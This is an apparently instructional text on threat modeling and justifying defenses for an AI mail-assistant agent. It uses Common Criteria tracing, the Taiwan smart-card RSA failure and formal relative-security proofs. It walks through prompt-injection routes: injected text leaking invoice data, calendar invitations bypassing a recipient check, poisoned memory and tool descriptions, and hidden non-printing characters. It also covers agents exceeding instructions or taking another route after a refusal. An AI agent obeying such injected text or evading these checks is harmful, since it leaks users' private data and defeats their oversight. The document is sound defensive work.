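Even a user who reads a permission prompt carefully may approve a harmful action. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Injected text in a vendor's note makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent later asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the user would see nothing wrong in the prompt.

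Eighty volunteers each used one of four versions of the approval screen, making 960 decisions in total, some of them about email and calendars. With a conventional prompt, participants approved 55% of the unsafe requests. The rate fell to 43% when the screen showed the exact details of the action, and to 33% when it also showed the user's original restriction and a full log. Adding a statement of the combined consequence to the same facts lowered it to 24%, though with 20 people per version this last improvement could be due to chance. The median decision took 33 seconds with that last screen and 16 with the conventional prompt. Half of the requests were unsafe, far more than in ordinary use, so participants had more reason than usual to be suspicious.

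Prompts can also be uninformative in simpler ways. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports about agents and files. In 31 of them, the user saw a prompt that showed a command but not its effect. One was a request to run a setup script, which could contain anything.

E1 must therefore assume both that the user reads the confirmation and that the user can tell from it whether the action is harmful. The maker can influence the second part, because the confirmation screen is inside the boundary. On present evidence, the defense against a threat that could cause serious loss should not depend on E1 alone. E1 may be more plausible for rare, important decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, although they may do so because they dislike the plan rather than because they see a danger.

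A framework can partly detect that E1 is false, for example by flagging approvals that come faster than anyone could read or by inserting harmless test prompts. It should not treat repeated approval as a sign of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that it may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. The study also raises the question of what a refusal means when the agent can find another way to do the same thing. If the user refuses to let the assistant email a letter to someone, the framework should also block it from sending that person the same letter in a calendar invitation.

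### The Taiwan identity cards

Taiwan started a digital certificate program for its citizens in 2003. With a smart card, people could file taxes or change a car registration online. Each card generated its own RSA key, whose public part contains a number *N*, the product of two large secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can sign as the card's owner. If the cards choose their primes at random, no two cards should ever share a prime.

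Bernstein, Chang and colleagues downloaded the public certificates in March 2012 for *Factoring RSA Keys from Certified Smart Cards* (2013). The certificates contained more than two million distinct older 1024-bit keys. The researchers first looked for shared primes. If *N*₁ = *p* × *q*₁ and *N*₂ = *p* × *q*₂, their greatest common divisor is *p*, which a computer can find quickly without factoring either number. The search took 45 minutes and broke 103 keys.

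One prime, the first above 2⁵¹¹ + 2⁵¹⁰, appeared in 46 keys. A card produces this prime if its random-number generator outputs only zeros and the software then sets the top two bits to one and moves up to the next prime. Other shared primes consisted of short repeating patterns such as 001001001, so the generator was evidently getting stuck in short cycles.

The researchers then listed the 164 primes that cycles of one, three, five or seven bits could produce and tried each on every key, which broke 18 more. Four more keys had a nine-bit cycle. In the remaining cases, some bits deviated from the pattern, and they used Coppersmith's method, which can recover a prime from partial knowledge of its bits. This brought the total to 184 keys, 81 of which shared no prime with any other.

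Both the chip and the card had certificates. Germany's information-security office, BSI (2004), had certified the chip, made by Renesas, at EAL4 with extra vulnerability analysis. BSI named "deficiency of random numbers" as a threat, whereas the list in the Windows 2000 case had omitted the important threat. BSI also reported that the generator met the requirements of its class.

The card's operating system, however, was outside the target of evaluation. Renesas supplied printed listings of code to test the generator during use and to post-process (scramble) its output before use. BSI wrote that the post-processing "shall be implemented by the embedded software developer," as described in a confidential guide. The evaluation assumed that developers would write software that met the conditions.

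Chunghwa Telecom's operating system for the card, HICOS, had two modes, and only "FIPS mode" included tests and post-processing. That mode is named after FIPS 140-2, the standard that the United States and Canada use to validate cryptographic products. In the other mode, the card made keys from the generator's raw output. sec-certs' *HICOS PKI Smart Card* records that the card's certificate carried the caveat "When operated in FIPS mode". The Taiwanese certificate authority estimated that about 10,000 cards had gone out in the other mode because of "human error", according to the researchers' website, SmartFacts' *Factoring RSA keys from certified smart cards*. The authority's website described the cards as high-security and accredited.

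FIPS mode might not have prevented every weak key. The standard required only a simple test that compares each 16-bit output with the previous one, and SmartFacts notes that this test alone would have missed some of the weak keys.

The authority's first response was also too narrow. When the researchers reported the 103 keys in April 2012, it revoked the certificates and replaced the cards for those keys only, although the shared primes showed that the generator itself was failing. After receiving a longer list in June 2013, it began tracing and replacing all the vulnerable cards in the batch through 408 registration offices.

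That October, Ray Dillinger complained on a cryptography mailing list that the certifiers had issued certificates even though someone had clearly skipped required steps. Slegers (2013), who had worked in smart-card certification for more than a decade, replied in *Broken RNG renders gov't-issued smartcards easily hackable* that this misunderstood the process. Slegers said the certificates applied only if the software ran the generator tests, and it had not. Certifying the chip and software together would have caught this, Slegers added, and card companies and European governments usually knew to ask for that. Dillinger (2013) answered in *Broken RNG renders gov't-issued smartcards* that this might move the blame but did not change the result.

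Slegers was right about the documents, but a stated condition protects nobody unless someone ensures it holds. The software developer provided the tests as required. Someone then had to put each card in the right mode, and the only safeguard against a mistake was the caveat on the certificate. SmartFacts likewise observes that BSI's condition on post-processing had "no enforcement mechanism". When the condition failed, nothing looked wrong, because a card with a worthless key could still sign. The authority signed every new key before use, and if it had searched for common divisors at that point, it would have exposed the keys that shared primes, but not the other 81.

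### Insecure defaults and optional safe modes

An agent framework with an optional sandbox has the same weakness as the HICOS card. If the maker tested the assistant with the sandbox on, the argument assumes that the operator switches it on, even if nobody wrote that assumption down. Pirch and colleagues found the sandbox off by default in OpenClaw and Nanobot, two popular open-source agents. Nanobot's developers left it off because it works only on Linux and they also support Windows and macOS. But most users lack the expert knowledge to choose stricter settings, and Pirch and colleagues conclude that a system should be secure by default.

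A safe default is not enough, because people switch it off. Before the automatic check became the default, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. Some users had turned it on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. Sandboxing is also inconvenient. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. A maker who relies on a strict default should therefore find out how many customers keep it.

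The surest remedy is to leave the unsafe mode out of the product. If customers need it, the framework can at least default to the safe mode. In recent versions of Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, a run with no permission mode set denies any call that needs approval, unless the developer has provided for it, for example with a rule. Claude Code can also override a bad setting. While its automatic check is on, it ignores any rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run, so this protection no longer depends on the operator being careful. Those rules apply again when the user switches to another mode.

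The maker should state which properties fail in any unsafe mode that remains, and the framework should show the current mode on screen and log it. The framework can also disable risky functions outside the safe mode, for example by blocking third-party tools from loading while the sandbox is off. An operator who has forgotten the setting will then notice the missing tool and look up the reason. The HICOS card could likewise have blocked key generation outside FIPS mode.

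## Tracing every threat to a mitigation and back

After listing the threats and drawing the boundary, a maker still has separate lists of threats and mitigations. Tracing links them in a table that a reviewer can read in both directions, from a threat to the mitigations against it and from a mitigation to the threats that justify it.

### The rules

Common Criteria splits the reasoning into two parts. The tracing records which objectives address which threats, policies and assumptions, and the justification explains why those objectives would be enough. The tracing has three rules:

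- Every threat, policy and assumption has at least one objective linked to it.
- Every objective links to at least one threat, policy or assumption.
- Objectives for the product never link to assumptions.

Similar rules apply one level down. Each of the product's objectives needs at least one functional requirement, and each requirement needs an objective.

Laboratories follow Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) and give a fail verdict when a threat has no linked objective. If an objective links to nothing, the author may have forgotten to record a link, left something out of the problem definition, or included an objective that serves no purpose. The most valuable discovery is a threat missing from the problem definition, because evaluators otherwise take the threat list as given.

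Several objectives may link to one threat, meaning they counter it together. Evaluators check that each one contributes, so an author can't strengthen a row by linking every objective to it.

The rule about assumptions prevents a circular argument, since a product can't make its own preconditions true. For example, the maker may want to claim that the framework's cap on the recipient list supports E2, the assumption that the operator keeps the list short. Under the rule, the cap links to T1 instead, and E2 covers only what the framework can't enforce, such as the operator choosing the right addresses.

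### One row from a current security target

The security target that Oracle (2025) issued in December for its AI Database 26ai has five threats, seven objectives for the product and 23 functional requirements. The threats and objectives come from a shared profile for databases. One threat concerns data left behind in storage:

| Step | Entry in the security target |
|---|---|
| Threat | T.RESIDUAL_DATA: a user or process gains access to data when the database reassigns a resource from one user to another |
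| Objective | O.RESIDUAL_INFORMATION: the product does not inappropriately disclose what a reassigned resource contained |
| Functional requirement | FDP_RIP.1: the old contents are unavailable after reassignment |
| Mechanism | The database overwrites the old contents |

A reader can go down the table to see what Oracle does about leftover data, or up it to see why the database overwrites storage. One objective and one requirement address the threat of leftover data, which the rules allow. Three objectives address the threat that somebody reads or changes the database's own security data without authorization.

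It also helps to start from an objective and look at all the threats linked to it. Countering four of Oracle's five threats depends partly on the objective of controlling users' logical access, so a flaw there would weaken most of the argument.

### Linking through objectives or directly

Common Criteria also allows a shorter layout, called direct rationale, which keeps the objectives for the environment but omits those for the product. The functional requirements are linked straight to the threats instead. The standard recommends putting the reasoning directly under each threat, where a reader will look for it.

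The National Information Assurance Partnership's *Protection Profile for Application Software* (2025) uses this layout for four threats. It lists 30 requirements against network attack, each with a one-sentence reason, although 20 are optional or depend on the product maker's choices. The layout is compact, but the profile doesn't explain what the 30 requirements should achieve together. The reasons can also fail to fit the threat. Under physical access, where the attacker wants stored data, the reason given for one requirement on random-number generation is that it supports "trusted communications", the same wording as under network attack. The requirement probably does help protect stored data, since encrypting it also takes random keys, but the stated reason is about network attack.

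For an agent framework, direct links suit threats that one exact rule can stop, such as T5. There, "A tool process can read no stored credential except its own" is both the property and the rule, so a separate objective would only repeat it.

Objectives are useful for threats that can take several routes, such as T1. If a maker links the mail tool's recipient rule directly to T1, the cell is filled, but nothing reminds the maker of the calendar tool, which T1's property also covers. The property also stays the same if the maker later replaces the recipient list with a different defense.

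Most agent threats have more than one route, so makers should generally keep the properties and link threats directly to rules only where the property and the rule are the same. A formal security target, however, must use one layout throughout, and a direct rationale target can claim conformance only to profiles in the same layout.

### Requirements traceability

Software engineers keep similar links for requirements traceability, which is the ability to follow a requirement back to its origin and forward to the design, code and tests that came out of it. As early as 1984, an IEEE standard specified that the origin of each requirement should be clear.

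Ten years later, Gotel and Finkelstein investigated why projects still had trouble with this, drawing on studies that involved over 100 practitioners. *An analysis of the requirements traceability problem* distinguishes what happens to a requirement before it enters the specification from what happens afterwards. Most of the problems people blamed on poor traceability came from the earlier period, when somebody decides that a requirement should exist.

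An agent project can easily have the same problem. The rule "refuse mail to unlisted addresses" may have code and passing tests even though nobody recorded that it exists because of T1. Developers then have no reason to apply the rule to a file-sharing tool they add a year later, or to keep it if they find it annoying.

NASA's *SWE-052*, a page in the agency's software engineering handbook, explains why the links should run both ways. A team can follow them forward to find missing functionality, such as a requirement that nobody has implemented or tested, and backward to find extra functionality, such as code with no requirement behind it. NASA calls such an item an "orphan" and wants the team to discuss whether it is necessary. If it is, the team adds the missing requirement. Unneeded features make the software more complex and create more places for problems to occur.

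In aviation, the links extend to the code. DO-178C, a standard for airborne software, requires developers to document how each level of requirements leads to the next, from system requirements to high-level software requirements, then low-level requirements, and finally source code. Both levels of software requirements also link to test cases. This account comes from *Live Traceability™ for Airborne Systems Development*, a page by Jama Software, which sells tracing tools. In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the FAA, the US aviation regulator, accepts the standard as one way to show compliance, though not the only one. A developer who chooses it must follow it in all applicable respects. Nobody requires this of agent makers, so a buyer should check that the maker's links extend to tests.

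### From a threat to a test

Together, the two methods give an agent maker a chain of six items: threat, property, mitigation, code location, default setting and test. The default setting is added for agents because a mitigation can be correct and well tested but switched off when the customer installs the product, as the sandboxes in OpenClaw and Nanobot were.

Here are two chains for the mail assistant:

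| Item | Recipient check | Credential isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | T1: an email makes the assistant send mailbox content outside | T5: a tool process reads stored credentials |
| Property | Mail content reaches only approved recipients | A tool process can read no stored credential except its own |
| Mitigation | The framework refuses mail to unlisted addresses | The framework keeps credentials outside the sandbox where tools run |
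| Code location | The check inside the mail tool's send function | The credential store and the sandbox's access rules |
| Default setting | On, with an empty list | On, and third-party tools do not load without the sandbox |
| Test | Send to unlisted addresses, including one with an approved person's display name | From inside the sandbox, try to open every other credential |

Each added item gives a reviewer something to compare. For example, the code location given for the recipient check is a single function in the mail tool. A reviewer who asks for a list of all functions that send anything out of the assistant will also find one in the calendar tool that never calls the check.

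NASA also requires links from requirements to non-conformances, which are recorded cases where the software fails a requirement. It requires these links even for classes of software where it doesn't require links to code. Agent makers should do the same. For example, if the bug tracker has an open report that the recipient check compares display names, the trace should list the report beside the check, so that anyone who looks up T1 sees it.

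For a small project, NASA considers a spreadsheet good enough if the team is diligent about updating it. It also suggests making one person responsible for the table and including each requirement's text as well as its number. Both suggestions suit a mail assistant, whose table is small but will go out of date whenever somebody changes a tool.

### The mail assistant's trace table

The maker of the mail assistant has seven mitigations:

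- M1: The model's supplier trained it to resist injected instructions.
- M2: A filter looks for injected instructions in incoming mail before the model reads it.
- M3: The framework enforces the recipient list on outgoing mail.
- M4: The framework asks the user to confirm risky actions.
- M5: The framework keeps credentials outside the sandbox.
- M6: The framework pins tool descriptions, which means that it stores the exact text it first accepted, and it checks the signature on any new version.
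- M7: A log records the assistant's actions, and the framework sends an alert about unusual ones.

| | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | M5 | M6 | M7 | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1: email causes a leak | x | x | x | | | | | 3 |
| T2: email causes an unrequested action | x | x | | x | | | | 3 |
| T3: third-party tool misdirects the assistant | | | | | | x | | 1 |
| T4: injected text acts through memory | | x | | | | | | 1 |
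| T5: tool process reads credentials | | | | | x | | | 1 |
| T6: model exceeds instructions | | | | x | | | x | 2 |
| Links | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 11 |

Each threat has exactly one property, so the table can omit the properties. It has 11 of 42 possible links. All six threats and all seven mitigations have at least one link, as the rules require. Three threats (T3, T4 and T5) are each linked to only one mitigation.

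Most of the empty cells should stay empty. The log (M7) records incidents of all six threats, but the maker shouldn't link it to all of them. An alert about a wrongly moved meeting usually comes in time to move it back, whereas nobody can recall a letter that has already reached a stranger, so M7 does almost nothing about the theft in T1.

M1's two links should count for less than the others. The maker treats the model as untrusted, so the argument can't rely on the model's training, and M1 has no code for a tester to examine. The maker can keep M1 in the table as something that makes attacks rarer, but should mark its links differently. Without them, the defense against T1 depends on M2 and M3, and the defense against T2 depends on M2 and M4.

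### Reading the table

An empty row would be a gap. This table has none, but only because the maker worded T4 to cover both text from mail and text from third-party tools. M2 filters only mail. If the maker splits T4 by source, the row for tool text is empty, because none of the seven mitigations checks what a tool's output puts into memory. Any threat whose entry points pass through different code is worth splitting.

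An empty column marks a mitigation that addresses none of the listed threats. Suppose the maker's website also advertises encrypted calendar storage. None of the six threats involves somebody reading the disk, so the new column would have no marks. The maker may have forgotten a threat, such as a stolen laptop, and should then add it. If nobody can name such a threat, the encryption can stay in the product but should be left out of the argument.

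A threat with only one mark in its row has a single point of failure, and how much that matters depends on the mitigation. T5 depends on M5, which is ordinary isolation code that testers can attack directly, so this case resembles Oracle's reliance on overwriting old data. T4 is worse because it depends on a filter that has to recognize hostile text in any phrasing, and a miss may do no visible harm until a later session. The maker should strengthen the defense against T4 first, perhaps by keeping text from mail and tools out of memory altogether.

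M2 also has more links to threats than any other mitigation. If an attacker gets past this filter, there is no defense against the mail half of T4 and one fewer defense against each of T1 and T2, so the maker should test M2 early and thoroughly.

But a threat that the maker left out, such as a backdoor in the model, has no row in the table, so the table can't show it as a gap. And a mark records only the maker's claim that a link exists. Oracle, for example, assumes that competent administrators manage the database, and links two environmental objectives to that assumption. The first, that the administrators are competent, plainly supports it. The second concerns procedures for protecting information, and Oracle's stated reason for the link is that these keep the network cabling "appropriately protected", which has nothing to do with the administrators' competence. Oracle gives the same reason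 for several other links, although an evaluator and a certifier had both commented on drafts of the document.

The link between M6 and T3 in the mail assistant's table is similarly suspect. M6 checks signatures on tool descriptions, but T3 includes a hostile toolmaker, who can sign a hostile description. Deciding whether M6 is enough requires a written justification.

### Why a percentage of threats covered is a poor measure

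A buyer can't compare two products by the percentage of threats with at least one mitigation. The rules don't allow a table to leave a threat uncovered, so every acceptable table scores 100%, including the mail assistant's.

The figure also depends on how the threats are worded. Splitting T4 lowers it to six out of seven, or 86%, even though the assistant hasn't changed and the new table describes it more accurately. The maker could get back to 100% by deleting the uncovered row. NSA's profile for Windows 2000 listed no threats at all, so it had no uncovered threats either.

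Even with a fixed list, the percentage counts all threats equally. An assistant with no defense against T1 scores 83%, and so does one with no defense against T5, although a user might care far more about one than the other. A threat covered only by a weak filter also counts as much as one covered by three strong barriers. Counting filled cells is no better, because the mail assistant's maker could raise its share of possible links from 26% to 38% just by linking the log to every threat.

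A buyer learns more from a short list of weaknesses. For this assistant, the maker would report that no mitigation covers tool text that enters memory. It would also report that T3, T5 and the mail half of T4 each depend on one named mitigation, and that two of the links depend on training by the model's supplier.

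## Justifying that the traced mitigations are enough

The mail assistant's trace table satisfies the tracing rules. The argument has problems at the next step, where the maker has to justify that the linked mitigations would be enough together.

### The evaluators' tests

The Common Criteria methodology tells evaluators to check three things in the justification for each threat:

- It shows whether the objectives remove the threat, diminish it or mitigate its effects.
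- The linked objectives are sufficient, so that achieving all of them deals with the threat.
- Each linked objective contributes something.

"Counter" can mean any of the three outcomes in the first test, so the maker should say which one applies. Otherwise, a buyer who reads that the product "counters" T1 may think that no letter can leak.

The test of contribution is easy to pass. If a door has two locks and either would keep a burglar out, both still contribute.

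According to the methodology, the tracing can be part of a justification but is not one by itself. If an objective only restates the intent to prevent a threat, the single sentence "Security Objective X directly counters Threat Y" is enough. For example, "Mail content reaches only approved recipients" directly counters T1, and a longer explanation would add nothing. It is harder to show that the rules achieve that property. Evaluators test sufficiency and contribution at this step too, and the methodology doesn't suggest a one-sentence justification for it. A maker who links mitigations straight to threats has combined the two steps and should write out the reasoning in full.

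### The logical form

Requirements engineers have a standard form for this reasoning. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set it out in 1997 in "Four dark corners of requirements engineering." University of Waterloo's *Terminology* summarizes their definitions. A requirement expresses what the customer wants. Domain knowledge describes the environment as it is without the machine, or in spite of it. A specification describes behavior that engineers can implement directly. The three should fit together like this:

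*D*, *S* ⊢ *R*

Here *D* is the domain knowledge, *S* the specification and *R* the requirement. ⊢ means that *R* can be proved from *D* and *S*. A case of this form is called a satisfaction argument, and *Requirements Satisfiability with In-Context Learning* (2024) credits Zave and Jackson with introducing it. The sufficiency claim for a certified product has the same form, with the environment's objectives as *D* and the functional requirements as *S*.

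*A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023) uses traffic lights as an example. The specification is that crossing directions never have a green light at the same time, and the requirement is that crossing traffic does not collide. The requirement follows from the specification only with the added assumption that drivers obey the law and their cars work. When such a proof fails, at least one of three things is wrong: the requirement is unreasonable, the system does too little, or the engineers have assumed too little about the environment.

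Adding an assumption is the repair that takes the least work and is easiest to abuse. The maker of the mail assistant could complete the proof for T1 by assuming that no attacker will think of calendar invitations. The proof would then be logically valid but rest on a false assumption.

Haley, Laney and colleagues (2008), in *Security Requirements Engineering*, therefore add a second part to the proof, an informal argument for each premise. In their example, a program displays personnel data on request, and only human-resources staff may receive it. The first attempt at a proof fails because the program answers every request and has no way to identify who sent it. They consider three repairs: a guard at the door, a login, and an assumption that only human-resources staff will use the program. They call the last one "dubious at best" and choose the login.

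The proof now has a premise that anybody with valid credentials works in human resources. Haley and colleagues test it by listing rebuttals, which are reasons a premise might fail. (Writers on safety and security arguments often call these defeaters.) For example, a member of staff might be dishonest. They answer this rebuttal by adding two functions to the program, which log every use of the credentials and email the department's director if someone uses them from outside the department. These functions make dishonesty easier to detect but don't prevent it. An unanswered rebuttal becomes an unstated assumption that the problem will not occur.

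An agent maker can do the same without formal logic. For each threat, the maker writes down the property, the rules the framework enforces and the assumptions about everything else, then checks whether the property follows. The maker then lists the reasons each rule or assumption might fail, and either answers each reason with a mitigation or a stated assumption or admits that this part of the threat remains.

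### Verdicts on the six threats

| Threat | Linked mitigations | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1: email causes a leak | M1, M2, M3 | Not justified | M3 checks outgoing mail but not calendar invitations |
| T2: email causes an unrequested action | M1, M2, M4 | Justified if users read and understand confirmations | M4 holds back every action that sends, deletes or changes something |
| T3: third-party tool misdirects the assistant | M6 | Not justified | A signature fixes the tool's description, not the data it returns |
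| T4: injected text acts through memory | M2 | Not justified | M2 screens incoming mail, not what the assistant writes to memory |
| T5: tool process reads credentials | M5 | Justified if the host enforces the sandbox | A tool can reach no stored credential except its own |
| T6: model exceeds instructions | M4, M7 | Justified if users read confirmations and act on alerts in time | M4 blocks some mistakes, and M7 helps the user undo others |

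All six threats have links, but only three have a justification.

The mitigations don't cover T1 because calendar invitations bypass M3, and neither the filter (M2) nor the model's training (M1) is reliable enough to make up for that. Extending M3 to invitations would not be enough, because a reply to a listed address could still carry the bank's letter.

For T3, a toolmaker can sign an honest description and later return a room booking that contains an instruction to forward the user's mail. For T4, the filter misses both text from tools and the notes the model writes, so an instruction that gets past it once can enter memory in new words.

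The verdict on T2 holds only if "risky actions" in M4 means everything that sends, deletes or changes something, including bookings made through third-party tools. Mail to colleagues must count too, even though no data would leave the company. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that an injected message could ask a coworker to approve a security-sensitive action or ignore an alert. The argument also depends heavily on E1, the assumption that users read what they approve. Since many people in the experiments approved harmful actions, the maker should claim only that M4 diminishes T2, and a reader who doesn't believe E1 should reject the verdict.

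The argument that the mitigations are enough is strongest for T5. One rebuttal is that the framework might write a credential into a log or an error message that a tool can read. The maker can answer this by removing credentials from both and keeping the log outside the sandbox. The argument still relies on E3, an uncompromised host.

The case for T6 is weaker because no rule can list everything a user would not have wanted. Where prevention isn't feasible, Haley and colleagues allow designers and customers to agree on detection and recovery instead, and M7 provides both. If a user confirms "clear Friday afternoon" without noticing that this cancels a client meeting, an alert can help the user restore the meeting, although it can't recall the cancellation notice. The assistant must also be unable to change M4's settings.

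### Designs that make an action impossible

The maker now has to repair T1, T3 and T4, and some repairs justify more confidence than others. A design can make a harmful action impossible, a proof can show that a property holds in a model of the agent, and a test can measure how often attacks succeed.

The only evidence available for M1 and M2 is a measured rate. If a filter stops most attacks in a test, that is some reason to think it reduces the threat from similar attacks, but the test result can't support a property that contains "only" or "no".

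Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six designs that apply the principle to some degree, and consider three of them for an assistant much like the one in the running example.

In the plan-then-execute design, the model chooses its actions before it reads any untrusted text. If the user asks the agent to email today's schedule to their boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then send one email to the boss's address. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't add another email or change the address, because the plan is already fixed, but it can still change what the email contains.

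The dual-LLM design uses one model that plans and calls tools but never sees untrusted text, and another that reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software passes values between them under names such as `$VAR$`, so the planning model can put an address in an email without seeing the address. In the code-then-execute design, the planning model writes a short program that calls the tools and uses other models to process the untrusted text.

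CaMeL, a 2025 system by Debenedetti and colleagues, follows this last design. It labels each value and checks the labels against a policy before each tool call. According to Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, CaMeL's security rests on an argument from its design, not on a proof. In Dongol's simplified model, the label check can block a leak completely, but it then also refuses the honest reply. The labels also miss some leaks. If a program sends "1" or "0" depending on the reading model's output about the user's private notes, neither number is private, but the choice between them reveals something about the notes. Dongol did not analyze CaMeL's strict mode, which is designed to close this gap.

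For the mail assistant, these designs do more against T2 than against T1. An email can no longer determine which actions the assistant takes, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues concede that it can still influence recipients or message text if the plan doesn't fix them. For instance, a reply to an attacker could carry private data in non-printing characters, which the user can't see. They expect this kind of assistant to lose little usefulness, because its choice of actions should rarely depend on untrusted text. That seems right for "tell my regular collaborators I'm on vacation", but less plausible for "do what this email asks", where the user lets the sender choose the actions.

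### Relative security

Dongol's November 2026 paper offers proofs about designs of this kind. The proofs first need a definition of a leak, which is hard to get right. A traditional definition, noninterference, requires that nothing the attacker receives depends on the user's private data. An assistant that answers meeting requests with the user's free times would fail this definition, even though the user wants it to share those times.

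Dongol instead compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent. Both follow the same plan under the same monitor, which is trusted code that allows or denies each tool call. The only difference is that the reference agent's model never follows instructions in untrusted text.

Take two runs in which the attacker sends the same emails, but the user's private data is *s*₁ in one and *s*₂ in the other. If the attacker observes different results, the agent leaks the pair (*s*₁, *s*₂), because the attacker can tell the two values apart. Let *L*(*A*) be the set of all pairs that agent *A* leaks. The real agent is relatively secure if

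*L*(real agent) ⊆ *L*(reference agent)

The reference agent must start with the same memory and trusted inputs, but it may need a different email to leak the same pair. Suppose the user lets the assistant send the calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An injected "send your calendar" instruction then gives the attacker nothing that a genuine meeting request would not, so this doesn't violate relative security. If the injection also makes the assistant include a password-reset code, relative security fails, because the reference agent never sends that code.

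The definition can be too permissive. For example, a reference agent might tell the attacker only whether one guess at a secret is right, while an injection makes the real agent send the whole secret. The real agent still passes because, for any two secrets, some guess would tell them apart. Dongol gives a stricter version that prevents this by not letting the reference agent's input depend on the secret. A monitor that denies every call also passes, so the maker must check separately that the assistant can still do its job.

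### Approving a tool and approving a call

One of Dongol's comparisons is directly relevant to M4. Alice's agent reads an email, she approves a reply, and the agent sends it. In one version, her approval lets the agent use the send tool once, with any content. After she approves but before the reply goes out, an injected instruction can make the agent use her approval to send private data. The monitor then blocks the reply she wanted because the approval has already been used.

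In the other version, Alice approves the exact recipient and text. An injected call can then succeed only if it sends that same reply, so the attacker can't send anything Alice hasn't approved. The mail assistant's confirmation step should work this way. If the prompt reads "Allow the assistant to send mail?", Alice is approving the tool rather than that particular message, even if the screen also shows a draft.

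Approving exact calls isn't secure against every attacker, however. If the private data happens to equal the approved reply, the injected call goes through and the reply leaves one step early. Someone who can time the messages learns that the two are equal. Dongol therefore gives each verdict a scope with three parts:

- what the attacker sees, such as the content and order of messages, their timing, or refused requests
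- how the model can misbehave, including which text it obeys and when
- what an obeyed instruction can do, from making one tool call to running a whole program or corrupting an answer

Exact approval is secure against an attacker who sees only the content and order of messages, if each injection is a single send request and the model does not obey injections forever. It leaks if the attacker can also see timing. A maker who reports only that the design is "proved secure" omits these conditions, which a buyer needs to know.

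Dongol also proves, more generally, that an agent is relatively secure whatever its plan if the monitor permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. This result again covers injections of a single call and an attacker who doesn't see timing, and it assumes that the model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance. The rule would suit an agent that only summarizes mail, but the mail assistant has to reply to messages after reading them, so exact approval fits it better.

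Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified these results and the verdicts on 25 small example agents. Applying the results to the mail assistant takes more work. The theory does not cover agents whose model chooses each call as it goes, so the maker would first have to adopt a fixed plan. It also excludes attacks that cause actions without leaking anything, which make up much of T2, and poisoned tool descriptions, which are part of T3. It assumes that every tool call passes through the monitor, but the mail assistant's calendar tool bypasses M3, so the proof would not apply until the maker had closed that gap. A calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders does not count as a trusted source, so even reading today's schedule exposes the model to untrusted text.

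### Repairing the three failures

Here is a poor justification for T1:

> M1, M2 and M3 directly counter T1. The model resists injected instructions, the filter removes them from incoming mail, and the recipient list prevents data from leaving.

The mitigations all contribute, but the text leaves unclear whether they remove the threat or only reduce it. The claim "prevents data from leaving" is also false, and readers could miss the mistake because the text doesn't specify which routes the list covers.

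To repair T1, the maker turns M3 into an outbound gate, a single piece of code that checks mail, invitations and calendar sharing. M4 also gets a link to T1 and now asks the user to approve the exact recipient and text. The maker can then write:

> These mitigations reduce T1 but do not remove it, because a user could still overlook a private detail in the text they approve. Mail content can leave the assistant by mail, in an invitation, through a shared calendar or in a call to a third-party tool. The first three routes pass through the outbound gate (M3), which refuses any address not on the list and treats writing to a shared calendar as sending the text to everyone who can see it. For a listed address, the gate removes non-printing characters, and the framework then shows the user the recipient and the full text and sends exactly what the user approves (M4). Third-party tools receive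 only the fixed fields described under T3. A new tool cannot bypass the gate, because the framework gives tools no other network access, apart from each third-party tool's connection to its own service. We assume that users read the text (E1), that the list is short (E2) and that the host is not compromised (E3). M1 and M2 make attacks rarer, but the argument does not depend on them.

This version is longer, but a tester can check nearly every sentence. It also shows that the defense against a serious leak to a listed address still depends mainly on E1. The maker could reduce that dependence by having the framework stop certain content, such as mail from the user's bank, from going to anyone else.

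For T3, the maker writes the description of each third-party tool, and M6 pins that text instead of the toolmaker's. This matters even with a fixed plan, because the model reads tool descriptions before it makes the plan. The framework also limits what each tool can receive and return. A room-booking tool receives a date, a time and a number of people, and returns a room number and a yes or no. A sentence such as "forward the latest letter from the bank" doesn't fit any of these fields. The tool can still return a false answer about whether a room is free, and a manipulated model could encode a little information in the number of people. The repair therefore reduces T3 but doesn't remove it, and tools that must return free text need a separate argument.

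For T4, the maker adds a mitigation, M8, in which the framework blocks writing to memory once a session has read mail, the calendar or a tool's output. M8 depends only on what the session has read, so the code doesn't have to judge any text. Checking the wording of each note wouldn't be enough, since a model can turn an attacker's instruction into "the user likes bank statements forwarded to this address." The user can still add notes by typing them on a settings screen.

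The drawback is that the assistant can't learn from mail that a supplier prefers Tuesday meetings. A maker who wants this feature could store such notes as untrusted and treat any session that loads them as if it had just read a stranger's email. One rebuttal is that an attacker could leave an instruction in a calendar entry, which works as a second memory. M8 doesn't stop this, but M4 makes the assistant ask before it acts on the entry. T4 therefore also needs a link to M4, and this part of its justification depends on E1.

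### Reviewing the argument

The person who wrote a justification is badly placed to find its gaps. In *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Software Assurance Standards*, Graydon and Kelly (2013) devised a method for reviewing standards that can help, and they tried it on Common Criteria.

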